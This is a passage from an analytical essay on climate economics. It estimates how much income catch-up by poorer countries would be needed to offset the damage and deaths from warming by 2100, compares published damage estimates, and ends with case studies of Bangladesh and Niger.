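To apply the formula to the whole world, we need today's incomes and a projection of where people will live. Global Justice Project's *Defining the Target* puts average income in sub-Saharan Africa at €290 a month, or about €3,500 a year. *Prosperity Within Limits?* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2026) gives a world average of €16,870, with €42,800 in Europe and €55,500 in North America and Oceania. These figures are adjusted for price differences between countries.

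Centre for Population (2025), an Australian government body, uses the United Nations population projections. The share of people living in low- and lower-middle-income countries rises from 50 per cent in 2025 to 68 per cent in 2100, while the population of upper-middle-income countries falls from 2.8 billion to 2 billion. China accounts for most of that fall, as its population is likely to drop from 1.4 billion to 633 million (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

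| | Average income, 2025 | People, 2025 | People, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | €47,000 | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Upper-middle-income countries | €18,000 | 2.8 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Poorer countries outside sub-Saharan Africa | €8,000 | 2.8 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | €3,500 | 1.3 billion | 3.5 billion |

The incomes of the top three groups are round estimates that reproduce the world average. The groups also overlap slightly, because a few African countries, such as South Africa, are in the upper-middle-income group.

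Suppose high-income countries stay at €47,000 and everyone else catches up with them at the same rate. The last column below gives the change in average utility on the logarithmic scale, where doubling everyone's income adds 0.69.

| Share of the gap closed each year | World average income, 2100 | Compared with today | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €13,400 | −21% | −0.33 |
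| 0.5% | €18,100 | +7% | +0.20 |
| 1% | €23,400 | +39% | +0.56 |
| 1.5% | €28,600 | +69% | +0.81 |
| 2% | €33,200 | +97% | +0.98 |
| Full convergence | €47,000 | +178% | +1.34 |

Without any catch-up, world average income falls by a fifth, even though no country gets poorer, because the population grows fastest where incomes are lowest. Sub-Saharan Africa has about one in six of the world's people today and would have about one in three in 2100. A person born in 2100 would therefore be more likely to be born poor than one born today.

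The claim that catch-up alone could double or triple average income therefore holds only if the rate of catch-up is about 2 per cent a year or more. Full convergence would almost triple the average. If everyone reached the present American level of €59,300, the average would be 3.5 times today's.

If poorer countries stop adopting new technology and can only add capital and skills, they can catch up much less. In the invented country above, capital and skills closed 45 per cent of the logarithmic gap. If that were possible everywhere, the world average would reach about €21,000, a quarter above today's. The exact figure depends on capital's share, and Verma argues that the usual assumption of one third everywhere underestimates capital's contribution. With a share of one half, the invented country would reach 40 per cent of the frontier instead of 28.

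New technology would make a big difference to all these figures. Liu and McKibbin describe an OECD projection in which technology worldwide eventually improves by 1 per cent a year. Over 75 years, that would roughly double every income in the table, so the average person would be better off than today even with no catch-up.

### The least catch-up that is enough

To estimate how much catch-up would offset both the damage from warming and the change in where people live, we can use two combinations of effects that cover most of the published estimates. In the milder one, warming lowers everyone's income by 5 per cent and raises death rates by 2 per cent. In the severe one, both figures are 10 per cent. Using the highest values for longer life from the earlier calculations, the loss is 0.07 on the logarithmic scale for the milder combination and 0.21 for the severe one.

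The severe combination is pessimistic even for a future with high warming. Budolfson and colleagues cite studies in which warming of 3 to 4°C causes losses of more than 10 per cent of GDP, but those losses already include deaths.

| | Least catch-up a year for average income to make up the loss | Least catch-up a year for average utility to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No damage from warming | 0.38% | 0.29% |
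| 5% lower incomes, 2% higher death rates | 0.50% | 0.36% |
| 10% lower incomes, 10% higher death rates | 0.75% | 0.51% |

Catch-up of half a per cent a year is roughly enough to offset the deaths caused by climate change, and three quarters of a per cent is enough even in the severe case. The threshold is lower for average utility because catch-up raises the incomes of the poorest people most.

In the milder case, most of the required catch-up only offsets population growth in poor countries. Much less catch-up is required when each group is compared with its own position today. In the severe case, the average person in sub-Saharan Africa would be better off than today if the region closed just over 0.1 per cent of the gap each year.

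People in high-income countries, by contrast, would have little left to copy if technology stopped advancing, although Europe could still approach American incomes. If warming lowers their incomes by 5 per cent and nothing else improves, they will be worse off than today. Milder winters may lower death rates in some but not all of these countries, as Carleton and colleagues project. So the world could be better off on average while a billion people are slightly worse off.

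These thresholds assume that warming lowers incomes once and does not slow catch-up. They also assume that every group loses the same share of its income, but Lomborg expects Africa's percentage loss to be nearly twice the world's.

### Longer lives from existing medicine

Health can also improve without new inventions. Vaccines, clean water, antibiotics and blood pressure pills already exist, and wider use of them could close much of the ten-year gap in life expectancy between Japan and Bangladesh.

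A 2 per cent rise in death rates shortens life by three months, which is 2.5 per cent of that gap. A 10 per cent rise shortens it by 13 to 18 months, or 11 to 15 per cent of the gap. Poorer countries would therefore need to close only a small part of the gap for their people to live longer than they do today, even in a hotter climate.

The projected rise in world life expectancy to about 82 years by 2100 requires no medical breakthroughs, because Japan has already passed that level. By the method used earlier, the eight extra years would add about 0.3 to 0.6 to average utility. The middle of that range is at least half the gain from doubling everyone's income. This would roughly cancel the losses in the milder case even without any income catch-up.

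Health can improve without incomes converging, as Becker, Philipson and Soares found for the decades after 1960. But many of the extra years of life depend on food, housing and hospitals that poor countries cannot afford without growth. Adding the full eight years to a large rise in income would therefore count some benefits twice.

The gain also depends on progress in the places where people die youngest. Populations are growing fastest there, so without that progress the world's average life expectancy would fall.

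### A scenario in which every country catches up

The World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, has worked out what complete convergence would involve. In the main scenario by Chancel and colleagues, income per person reaches €60,000 in every country by 2100, about the present level in Denmark and the United States. Income grows by 0 to 0.5 per cent a year in North America, Oceania and Europe, and by 3 to 4 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and South and South-East Asia. The world average rises about 3.6-fold.

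The richest countries still become more productive here, so the frontier advances even though their incomes hardly change. An hour of work in North America and Europe produces €66 to €68 today and €125 in 2100, which requires productivity to grow by 0.8 to 0.9 per cent a year. People use the gain to work less, and the average worker's hours fall from about 2,100 a year to 1,000.

If an hour of work never produced more than €68, people working the scenario's short year would have an income of about €33,000. They could reach nearly €60,000 by working as much as Americans do now. Existing technology is therefore enough to reach the scenario's income target, but only if people work longer hours than the scenario assumes.

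Chancel and colleagues argue that the required growth has precedents. Productivity in sub-Saharan Africa would have to rise by 4.5 per cent a year until 2100, slightly less than the 4.7 per cent that East Asia managed between 1990 and 2025. However, sub-Saharan Africa would have to sustain that growth for 75 years, more than twice as long as East Asia did. To reach 95 per cent of €60,000 by 2100, it would have to close more than 5 per cent of the logarithmic gap each year.

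Even the more optimistic climate scenarios assume far less catch-up than this. Chancel and colleagues point out that in SSP1, sub-Saharan Africa still has about a third of the income of the richest regions in 2100, which means closing roughly 1.2 per cent of the gap each year.

Chancel and colleagues estimate that the scenario, including clean energy, schools and health care, would cost a total of 10 to 12 per cent of world GDP every year from 2030 to 2060, and they want the world's rich to pay for it. They present full convergence as a goal, but say that persistent inequality is the most likely future.

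Convergence would also slow population growth, because birth rates tend to fall as countries get richer. The assumed world population in 2100 is 9.4 billion instead of 10.2 billion, with 2.9 billion in sub-Saharan Africa instead of 3.5 billion. This smaller population would weaken the population effect that pulls down the world average.

### Whether poor countries are catching up

Poor countries fell behind between 1980 and 2000. Verma finds that the income gap then narrowed by 0.62 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, and by 1.5 per cent a year outside sub-Saharan Africa. The Center for Global Development gives a similar rate of 0.7 per cent a year for 2005 to 2015. It also reports that average growth was below zero in 42 per cent of low-income countries in the 1980s, but in only 16 per cent in the 2000s and 2010s.

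At 0.62 per cent a year, average income in 2100 would be about 15 per cent higher than today. This increase is enough to make up for the milder losses. In the severe case, it makes up for the loss in average utility but not the loss in average income.

But it would be risky to assume that poorer countries will normally catch up as fast as they did from 2000 to 2019. Across all countries, the income gap widened about twice as much between 1980 and 2000 as it narrowed afterwards. The rich country in Verma's comparison had 19 times the income of the poor one in 1980, 32 times in 2000 and 25 times in 2019.

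Different measures can make the same history look much better or worse:

- Verma gives every country equal weight, so China counts no more than Togo. Paul and Sumner weight countries by population and find that inequality between them fell sharply from 1990 to about 2015, with the Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) dropping from 0.68 to 0.44. Without China and India, it rose from 0.55 to over 0.62 by 2024.
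- Brookings compares people instead of countries. The richest tenth of the world's population consumed about 40 times as much per person as the poorest half in 2000, and 18 times as much in 2025.
- The economists Hickel and Sullivan find that the gap between the global North and South has grown by 170 to 270 per cent since 1960, according to AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*. An increase this large probably refers to the gap in money. If one country goes from $2,000 to $6,000 and another from $20,000 to $50,000, the gap in money more than doubles even though the poorer country has caught up slightly in relative terms.

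Estimates of catch-up for the average person in 2100 should weight countries by their populations in 2100. China's growth raised the past average a great deal, but it can raise the future average much less, because China's population will shrink and the country has already closed much of the income gap with rich countries. Future catch-up will depend more on India and Africa.

If every region outside sub-Saharan Africa keeps closing 1.5 per cent of the income gap each year while sub-Saharan African incomes stay where they are, world average income rises by 35 per cent by 2100. Average utility rises by only 0.20, however, and the severe losses from warming would cancel that entire gain.

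Catch-up has stalled since the pandemic. By 2028, developing countries other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap, according to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026). The poorest countries have done worst. Kose and Lee report in the World Bank's *The post-pandemic recovery* that the gap between low-income and advanced economies widened by about 10 per cent between 2019 and 2025. In nearly 60 per cent of countries affected by conflict or weak government, people were still poorer in 2025 than before the pandemic.

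A lost decade hurts the people living through it, but its effect is smaller over 75 years. If a country at a tenth of frontier income makes no progress for eight years and then closes 2 per cent of the gap each year, it reaches 55 per cent of the frontier in 2100 instead of 60. The greater worry is that the causes may persist. According to a World Bank (2026) press release, government debt in developing economies has risen from under 40 per cent of GDP in 2010 to over 70 per cent, which makes it harder for them to invest or to cope with the next crisis.

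Long-run forecasts rarely consider that catch-up might fail. Liu and McKibbin surveyed 22 global projections and found that all of them assume some convergence in technology. In the OECD projection, countries close 2.4 per cent of the gap in labour efficiency each year, almost four times the rate at which Verma finds incomes converged after 2000. Yet low-income countries as a group have barely grown since 1960. This somewhat understates how much poor countries have grown, because the group is defined by income in 2024, so any poor country that grew quickly has already left it. But it does show that some countries can go more than sixty years with little growth.

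### Emissions from catch-up

Catch-up growth with existing technology could cause very different amounts of warming, because existing technology includes both coal plants and solar panels.

The world now emits greenhouse gases equivalent to about 57 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.4 kilograms per euro of output. Suppose first that emissions per euro never fall and that poorer countries close 2 per cent of the income gap each year. Cumulative emissions would then reach roughly 7,000 billion tonnes by 2100. Chancel and colleagues project warming of 4.8 to 4.9°C for only slightly higher emissions. Deaths would be near the top of the published range, but the gain from catch-up, 0.98 on the logarithmic scale, would still be more than four times the severe loss.

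Poorer countries do not have to copy the present mix, however. Chancel and colleagues also project warming for worlds in which every country converges to the same income and people do not change what they eat or buy:

| Income per person everywhere in 2100 | Warming if countries keep their climate pledges | Warming with a fast move to clean energy |
|---|---|---|
| €15,000 | 2.3°C | 1.9°C |
| €30,000 | 2.7°C | 2.0°C |
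| €45,000 | 3.0°C | 2.1°C |

Closing 2 per cent of the gap each year leads to an average income of about €33,000, so warming would be a little under 3°C if countries kept their pledges. Bressler and colleagues estimate that death rates rise by 2 per cent at close to that level of warming. The milder combination of losses therefore fits this scenario better than the severe one.

The fast path is harder to reconcile with the assumption of no new technology. Existing wind, solar and nuclear technology can replace most fossil fuels in electricity generation. But the path also cuts emissions from industrial processes by 90 per cent. That requires far more carbon capture at cement and chemical plants than anyone has achieved, as well as new ways of making some materials.

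Sharing income more equally does not itself add to emissions. Chancel and colleagues find almost the same warming in a world where every country reaches €120,000 as in a very unequal world with a similar total output. Warming depends on how much the world produces and how. Poor countries could therefore catch up without extra warming if rich countries grew less or if everyone used cleaner energy.

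## If warming slows growth itself

The calculations for a frozen frontier treated economic damage as a single cut of 5 or 10 per cent in everyone's income. If warming makes economies grow more slowly instead, the loss gets bigger every year, and hot countries could stop catching up.

### How the two kinds of damage diverge

Suppose that income would grow by 2 per cent a year without warming. After *T* years, its size compared with the starting level is

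with a 5 per cent level effect: 0.95 × 1.02^*T*

with a growth effect of size *d*: (1.02 − *d*)^*T*

The table shows how far each falls short of 1.02^*T*, the income without warming.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect of 5 per cent | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Growth slower by 0.1 points a year | 1% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Growth slower by 0.25 points a year | 2% | 6% | 12% | 17% |
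| Growth slower by 1 point a year | 9% | 22% | 39% | 52% |

Even a growth effect of a tenth of a percentage point overtakes the level effect after about 52 years.

It is hard to tell from past data which kind of damage heat does, because output falls in a hot year either way. After a level effect, growth is unusually fast the following year as the economy returns to its old path, whereas after a growth effect the economy never makes up the lost output.

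### The estimate by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel

The best-known evidence for a growth effect comes from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*. They compared 166 countries with themselves in hotter and cooler years between 1960 and 2010. They removed the effects of anything that stayed constant in a country, changed gradually there, or affected every country in the same year. Leaving rainfall aside, temperature affects growth roughly as follows:

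effect on annual growth, in percentage points = 1.27*T* − 0.049*T*²

Here *T* is a country's average annual temperature. Growth is fastest at about 13°C, so warming helps colder countries and harms hotter ones, and the harm per degree increases as a country gets hotter.

Burke and colleagues apply this formula to each year of a steadily warming future. A hypothetical country that averages 25°C and warms by 4°C between 2010 and 2100 has an annual growth rate 5.5 percentage points lower by the end than it would without warming, and 2.6 points lower on average over the period. Its income in 2100 is about 90 per cent lower than it would have been. With the same warming, a country that starts at 8°C ends up about 90 per cent richer than it would have been.

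They project that very high emissions (RCP8.5) would reduce average world income in 2100 by 23 per cent under fast growth (SSP5). The reduction would be 75 per cent in the poorest 40 per cent of countries, while the richest fifth would gain slightly. The uncertainty is large, with a 29 per cent chance that warming raises world output.

All these losses are relative to a future without warming. Burke and colleagues also project that 5 per cent of countries will be poorer in 2100 than they are today if growth is fast, and 43 per cent if it is slow (SSP3).

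The invented hot country ends up richer than it started only if it would have grown by more than 2.6 per cent a year without warming. Most poor countries grow faster than that in SSP5, but many do not in SSP3, which is why the two shares differ so much. The percentage loss in world income is nearly the same in both scenarios, at 23 and 26 per cent, but SSP3 has much less growth to offset it.

Burke and colleagues also found little sign that wealth protects an economy from heat. Rich and poor countries responded similarly at similar temperatures, and the response was almost the same in 1960–1989 as in 1990–2010. In the mortality studies, by contrast, rising incomes prevent many deaths. However, the data include few hot, rich countries, so the comparison at high temperatures is weak.

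The case for a permanent growth effect is weaker still. Burke and colleagues estimate that an extra degree at 25°C lowers growth by 1.16 percentage points when they include only the current year's temperature. When they add the previous five years, the total reduction is 0.85 points with a standard error of 0.72, so it could easily be zero. They say they cannot rule out either a growth effect or a temporary level effect, but their projections treat the effect as permanent.

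### Why growth rates may not diverge forever

Nath and colleagues describe the spread of technology across borders with this formula:

*Q* = *µ* × (own *Q* last year)^(1 − *ω*) × (frontier *Q* last year)^*ω*

*Q* is how efficiently a country produces, *µ* is how good it is at adopting and inventing methods, and *ω* is the weight on foreign technology, estimated from past growth at about 0.075.

That small weight makes a large difference over time. Suppose heat permanently lowers *µ* by 1 per cent. If *ω* were zero, the country would fall another 1 per cent behind every year and be about 53 per cent less productive after 75 years. With *ω* at 0.075, the technology it takes from abroad eventually stops it from falling further behind. The loss levels off at roughly 12 per cent, and about half of it occurs in the first nine years.

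Past growth supports this. Nath and colleagues find that differences between countries in productivity levels persist, but differences in growth rates mostly do not. On average, a country 1°C hotter than another has 8.2 per cent lower income, but it grew only 0.025 percentage points a year more slowly between 1970 and 2019, a difference that could be due to chance. If the formula by Burke and colleagues applied to permanent differences in climate, a country at 25°C would grow about 7 percentage points a year more slowly than an otherwise identical one at 13°C.

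Hot countries often have weaker institutions, which may explain part of the 8.2 per cent difference, so that figure is not a safe estimate of what warming would do. If heat did cause the whole difference, 4°C of warming would eventually lower incomes by nearly 30 per cent.

Nath and colleagues also estimate how unusually hot years affect output over the following decade. In hot countries, output falls by about 1 per cent after a year that is 1°C hotter than expected, and it stays low for years, partly because some of the extra heat persists. They compare three ways of projecting the effect of another 3.7°C of global warming by 2099. The middle column shows their own estimate, and the last column uses the results of Burke and colleagues.

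| Change in income in 2099 | Level effect only | Lasting but temporary growth effect | Permanent growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −5% | −21% | −86% |
| Middle East and North Africa | −4% | −20% | −83% |
| Asia | −4% | −18% | −73% |
| South and Central America | −3% | −16% | −75% |
| North America | −1% | −10% | −20% |
| Europe | 0% | +1% | +97% |
| World GDP | −2% | −12% | −27% |
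| Average across the world's people | −4% | −16% | −59% |

The last two rows differ because most people live in hot countries that produce a small share of world output. The average across people is more relevant than GDP to whether people are better off.

Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution of climate damages in convergence-consistent growth projections*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Their model follows the standard theory of investment:

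growth = *g* − *λ* × (log income − log of its long-run path)

If a hot year pushes income below its path, growth then speeds up by an amount that depends on *λ*. If heat permanently lowers a country's productivity, it lowers the path itself. Investment falls until the country has only as much machinery as it can use profitably, and then growth returns to its old rate, *g*.

Including convergence barely changes the measured effect of temperature on past output, but leaving it out of a projection sets *λ* to zero, which makes every setback permanent. With convergence included, Harding and colleagues project that world income under RCP8.5 falls by about 8.5 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent by the earlier method. The Gini coefficient for inequality between countries rises by just under 8 per cent instead of 118 per cent.

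They also point out an odd consequence of permanent growth effects. A country can't lose more than all of its income, but gains have no limit, so in the long run the gains of cold countries would exceed the losses of hot ones, and global warming would make the world as a whole richer.

These are good reasons to doubt that heat lowers growth forever, but they do not settle the question. Nath and colleagues say that their temperature data alone cannot rule out an *ω* of zero, so they rely on the wider history of economic growth. Also, about 35 per cent of people today live in countries that would become hotter than any in their data.

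### Higher estimates, and one retraction

According to Nath and colleagues, Bilal and Känzig (2024) project a 46 per cent fall in world GDP by 2100. Bilal and Känzig compare the world's output with its temperature instead of comparing countries. Their method can detect damage that affects every country in the same year, which Burke and colleagues remove from their data. But they have only one world to observe, so it is harder to separate the effect of a hot year from that of an oil crisis or a recession.

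Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) published an even higher estimate in *Nature*. They projected that warming would lower world income by 19 per cent by 2049, and critics noted that their results implied a loss of 62 per cent by 2100. They retracted the study in December 2025 (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025).

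One reason was an error in the data for Uzbekistan. According to the institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the figures for 1995–1999 used the wrong exchange rates and so did not match those from 2000 onwards. The Daily Climate reports that the data seemed to show the country's output falling by 90 per cent in 2000. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 62 to 23 per cent in 2100 and from 19 to 6 per cent around mid-century.

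The other problem was that nearby regions often boom and slump together, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated regions would. Schötz (2025) argued in *Matters Arising* that the study therefore understated its uncertainty. After corrections, the estimated mid-century loss was 17 per cent, and the likely range widened from 11–29 to 6–31 per cent. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the authors planned to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revised analysis still does not account for strong correlations between distant regions.

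The original 62 per cent is therefore not usable. The revised 17 per cent is a live estimate, but a very uncertain one.

Mohaddes and Raissi (2024), in *Rising Temperatures, Melting Incomes*, show that estimated losses depend heavily on the baseline. In their model, temperature harms growth only when it departs from a country's norm, usually its average over the previous 30 years. Losses grow while the world warms and level off once temperatures stabilise. With high emissions, world income per person in 2100 is 10 to 14 per cent lower than if warming continued at its 1960–2014 pace. If people take a century to adapt, it is 20 to 24 per cent lower than it would be with no further warming.

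Warming can cause large losses without permanently slowing growth. Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021), in *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, model 18 regions, with poorer countries catching up and heat lowering output directly. In their worst case, 3.1°C of warming lowers world GDP in 2100 by 14.7 per cent, but India's by 38.6 per cent and sub-Saharan Africa's by 33 per cent. Poorer countries still catch up, and China produces almost a third of the world's output by the end of the century.

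Researchers are still revising these estimates. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, takes into account that some seasons warm more than others. This adds 0.052 percentage points to the estimated reduction in annual growth around mid-century, or about 16 per cent of the damage found by the usual method. The total reduction is nearly 0.4 points a year. If growth stayed that much slower for 75 years, incomes would be about a quarter lower.

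### Adding up the damage sector by sector

The lowest estimates come from models such as William Nordhaus's DICE, which draw on separate studies of farming, energy and other sectors. In a recent version by Barrage and Nordhaus, 3°C of warming reduces world GDP by 1.6 per cent, or by 3.1 per cent with an allowance for tipping points and harms that markets do not price. If damage rises with the square of the warming, as these models often assume, a 3.1 per cent loss at 3°C becomes 5.5 per cent at 4°C, close to the 5 per cent that Halstead considers most credible.

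In DICE, a hot year lowers output only in that year and, by assumption, has no direct effect on productivity growth. Nath and colleagues find losses three to six times as large as those from such level effects alone.

The statistical studies omit different effects of warming. Burke and colleagues leave out rising seas and tropical cyclones. None of the studies based on past temperatures can fully capture mass migration, broken supply chains or tipping points that have not yet occurred. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) notes that one common method omits deaths and sea-level rise, while another omits deaths from wildfire smoke and effects on growth.

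Unlike the statistical estimates, sector-by-sector totals often include deaths already, so adding a separate death toll to them overstates the loss.

### What is left after the damage

Kenny (2022), in *Climate Change May Have Only Small Effects on Long-Run Global GDP*, compares the losses from warming with the growth economists expect. In the fast-growth scenario used by Burke and colleagues, the world economy would be 15.6 times as large in 2100 as in 2010 without warming. It would be about 12 times as large under their central estimate of the damage, and still about seven times as large in a bad case with a loss of 50 per cent.

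Kenny describes the bad case as one with very low growth, but the calculation subtracts the 50 per cent loss from the fast-growth total. The next table applies the losses from each version of Burke and colleagues' model to the matching scenario. It uses Lomborg's figures for income per person before damage, which are 14.3 times the 2010 level in SSP5 and 2.3 times in SSP3.

| How countries respond to heat | Loss, fast growth | Income compared with 2010 | Loss, slow growth | Income compared with 2010 |
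|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike (main estimate) | 23% | 11 times | 26% | 1.7 times |
| Rich and poor differently | 15% | 12 times | 24% | 1.7 times |
| Rich and poor differently, with delayed effects | 50% | 7 times | 59% | 0.9 times |
| All alike, with delayed effects | 74% | 3.7 times | 75% | 0.6 times |

People end up much richer than in 2010 on every estimate if growth is fast, but if it is slow, the average person ends up poorer on the two estimates that include delayed effects. Those two are the most uncertain, and they assume that warming permanently affects growth in a world as hot as under RCP8.5. But they show that Kenny's reassuring result depends heavily on fast growth.

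Kenny does not think a rising average makes climate change a small problem. An economy can recover from a disaster without anything making up for the deaths. The United States bombed North Vietnam heavily in the 1960s, destroying more than half of its bridges and killing at least tens of thousands of people, yet by 2002 economists could find no lasting effect on poverty or consumption.

The damage also falls unevenly, which averages do not show. As Kenny observes, it is worse for a tenth of the population to lose half their income than for everyone to lose 5 per cent. On the logarithmic scale, the first lowers average utility by 0.07 and the second by 0.05.

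### Which estimates would overturn the result

If the frontier does not grow, there is much less growth to lose. Complete convergence would raise average utility by 1.34, but at the 2000–2019 pace of catch-up, which closed 0.62 per cent of the gap a year, the gain would be only about 0.30.

The table shows how fast poorer countries would have to catch up for average utility in 2100 to match today's. Every row adds the highest published death toll, a 10 per cent rise in death rates. For the three estimates marked "by region", the calculation roughly matches each region's loss to the income groups from the frozen-frontier calculation. For the others, it assumes that everyone loses the same percentage.

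| Estimate of income damage | Loss of world income | Least catch-up a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sector-by-sector models, 4°C | 5% | 0.45% |
| Harding and colleagues | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Nath and colleagues, by region | 12% | 0.6% |
| Mohaddes and Raissi, highest estimate | 24% | 0.7% |
| Kotlikoff and colleagues, worst case, by region | 15% | 0.8% |
| Bilal and Känzig | 46% | 1.3% |
| Kotz and colleagues, retracted | 62% | 2.4% |
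| Burke and colleagues, by region | 27% | no rate is enough |

If poorer countries keep catching up at about the pace of 2000–2019, catch-up still offsets the deaths caused by climate change under the lower estimates of the economic loss from warming, though only barely under the estimate by Nath and colleagues. Under the loss projected by Bilal and Känzig, poorer countries would have to catch up about twice as fast. To keep average income at today's level as well, they would have to close about 1.8 per cent of the income gap with richer countries each year.

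Burke and colleagues' main estimate is that warming would lower world income by 23 per cent. If everyone lost that share of their income, catch-up of 0.7 per cent a year would be enough. But they project losses of 70 to 90 per cent in the regions where most people will live. These losses would lower average utility by about 1.35, which would cancel the gain from even complete convergence before counting any deaths.

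Such a large loss is unlikely, partly because it requires the temperatures of RCP8.5. If poorer countries catch up and countries keep their climate pledges, the world would warm to about 3°C above pre-industrial temperatures, about 1.8°C more than the warming that Mohaddes and Raissi say has already occurred. By Nath and colleagues' estimates of the loss per degree, this further warming would lower world GDP by 4 to 6 per cent and sub-Saharan Africa's by about 10 per cent. Offsetting these losses and a 2 per cent rise in death rates would require catch-up of about 0.4 per cent a year.

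A permanent growth effect is also harder to believe if the technological frontier stops advancing. Hot countries would have to become poorer year after year, even though they could still adopt better methods from abroad. Rich countries have little left to copy, so they could not make up a loss like the 10 per cent that Nath and colleagues project for North America under high warming.

One can also express the damage as slower catch-up. Sub-Saharan Africa now has about 7 per cent of the average income of high-income countries. If it closed 1 per cent of the gap each year without climate damage, it would reach 29 per cent by 2100. The 21 per cent loss projected by Nath and colleagues would lower that to 23 per cent, the same share it would reach by closing 0.8 per cent of the gap each year without damage. The 86 per cent loss from a permanent growth effect would lower it to 4 per cent, leaving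 people there with little more than half of today's income.

For the worst-affected countries, Nath and colleagues project income losses of nearly 30 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent under the method of Burke and colleagues. Even on the lower estimate, such a country would need underlying growth of 0.4 per cent a year to be no poorer in 2099 than in 2010. On the higher estimate it would need 3.2 per cent a year, well above the frontier's long-run growth of about 2 per cent.

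## Hot countries that have not caught up

Average world income can rise while some countries stay poor for generations. Halstead lists 29 countries that are still close to subsistence after 70 years. Many of them are in Africa, where the United Nations expects 36 per cent of humanity to live by 2100.

Halstead concludes from past growth rates that a significant fraction of the world's people, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, will not be much better off than people are today. Halstead also draws the stronger conclusion that climate change may leave a significant fraction worse off than today, which is true only if the damage from warming exceeds their countries' economic growth.

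The record also weakens a common argument in climate economics that future losses should count for less because future people will be richer and will miss a dollar less. With log utility, a dollar lost in 75 years matters less than a quarter as much as one lost today if incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, but just as much if incomes stay flat. Halstead therefore argues that economists should discount each region's losses according to its own likely growth.

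### The growth record

Bangladesh would probably have been on Halstead's list in 1990, but its income per person has roughly tripled since 2000. Growth has slowed to around 3 per cent a year or less since 2023.

Niger, by contrast, has a lower income per person than it had at independence in 1960. Most of the fall came before 2000, and income has since grown by a little over 1 per cent a year. A coup and sanctions hurt the economy in 2023, and new oil exports boosted it greatly in 2024. Halstead also sees some improvement since 2000 among the 29 countries, but low-income countries as a group have fallen further behind since the pandemic.

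The future average depends heavily on these countries. According to Asia Times, six of the fifteen most populous countries in 2100 will be ones where income per person is now under $7,000. The largest are Pakistan, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### Bangladesh and Niger

These are round figures, with incomes adjusted for differences in prices. The last row is a projection for 2050, when the world would be 2.1°C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

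| | Bangladesh | Niger |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | about $9,000 | about $1,800 |
| Life expectancy | 75 years | 61 years |
| Growth in income per person since 2000 | 4 to 5% a year | a little over 1% a year |
| Extra deaths per 100,000 a year by 2050 | 24 | 68 |

Grover-Kopec and colleagues project a larger increase in deaths for Niger than for any other country. The figure for Bangladesh comes from the same research. It appears in The Financial Express' *Country braces for higher heat-related mortality* (2026), which also gives figures of 22 for Dhaka and 36 for Khulna.

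Income can make a big difference to death rates even where the climate is much the same. Djibouti and Kuwait are similarly hot, but Grover-Kopec and colleagues project 55 extra deaths per 100,000 people in Djibouti and 25 in Kuwait, which is much richer.

However, growth protects people only if it brings them electricity and cooling. Eos' *A Changing Climate Will Lead to More AC in Wealthier Countries* describes an analysis of 18 hot countries where energy use will probably grow little. These countries have 676 million people today, and heat combined with scarce energy could kill about 377,000 people there each year from 2050. The affected areas include parts of Bangladesh as well as Niger, so even a country with fast-growing incomes may not get enough cooling.

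### The growth each country needs

How fast must a country grow for its people in 2100 to be exactly as well off as today? On the scale used for the world average, that happens when

*e* × *u* = *e*′ × (*u* + log *m*)

Here *e* is life expectancy today, *e*′ is life expectancy after the extra deaths, and *u* is the utility of a year of life. *m* is income in 2100, after climate damage, as a multiple of today's income. If warming lowers income by a share *D*, the required growth rate *g* over 75 years is given by

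(1 + *g*)^75 = *m* / (1 − *D*)

In Niger, 2°C of further warming would shorten life by about two years. With *u* set at 5, so that a year of life counts as heavily as in the United States, income after damage would have to be about 18 per cent higher than today to make up for the lost years. If warming also reduces income by 16 per cent, income before damage would have to be 41 per cent higher than today, which requires growth of 0.5 per cent a year.

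| | Rise in death rate | Loss of income | Growth needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2°C of further warming** | | | |
| Bangladesh | 5% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Niger | 11% | 16% | 0.5% |
| **Very high emissions, temporary effect on growth** | | | |
| Bangladesh | 9% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Niger | 25.5% | 30% | 1.0% |
| **Very high emissions, permanent effect on growth** | | | |
| Bangladesh | 9% | 90% | 3.2% |
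| Niger | 25.5% | 94% | 4.4% |

The 25.5 per cent death rate for Niger is a projection by Bressler and colleagues. The other death rates were calculated by applying their formulas to each country's approximate climate. All the rates leave out the protection that higher incomes bring, because incomes hardly rise at the lower growth rates in the table.

The temporary losses are based on projections by Nath and colleagues of an 18 per cent loss for Asia and nearly 30 per cent for the worst-affected countries. Bangladesh is hotter than most of Asia, so the loss assumed in the table is 25 per cent. The permanent losses are calculated using the method of Burke and colleagues.

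Economic growth in Bangladesh would offset the deaths caused by climate change by a wide margin, unless heat permanently slows that growth. If it does, growth at the average rate since 2000 would still be enough, but growth at the slower recent rate might not be.

Niger's margin is much smaller. If its economy keeps growing as it has since 2000, its people will be better off than they are now after 2°C of further warming, but only about as well off as they are now under very high emissions. If it instead grows as it has since 1960, they will be worse off in every case.

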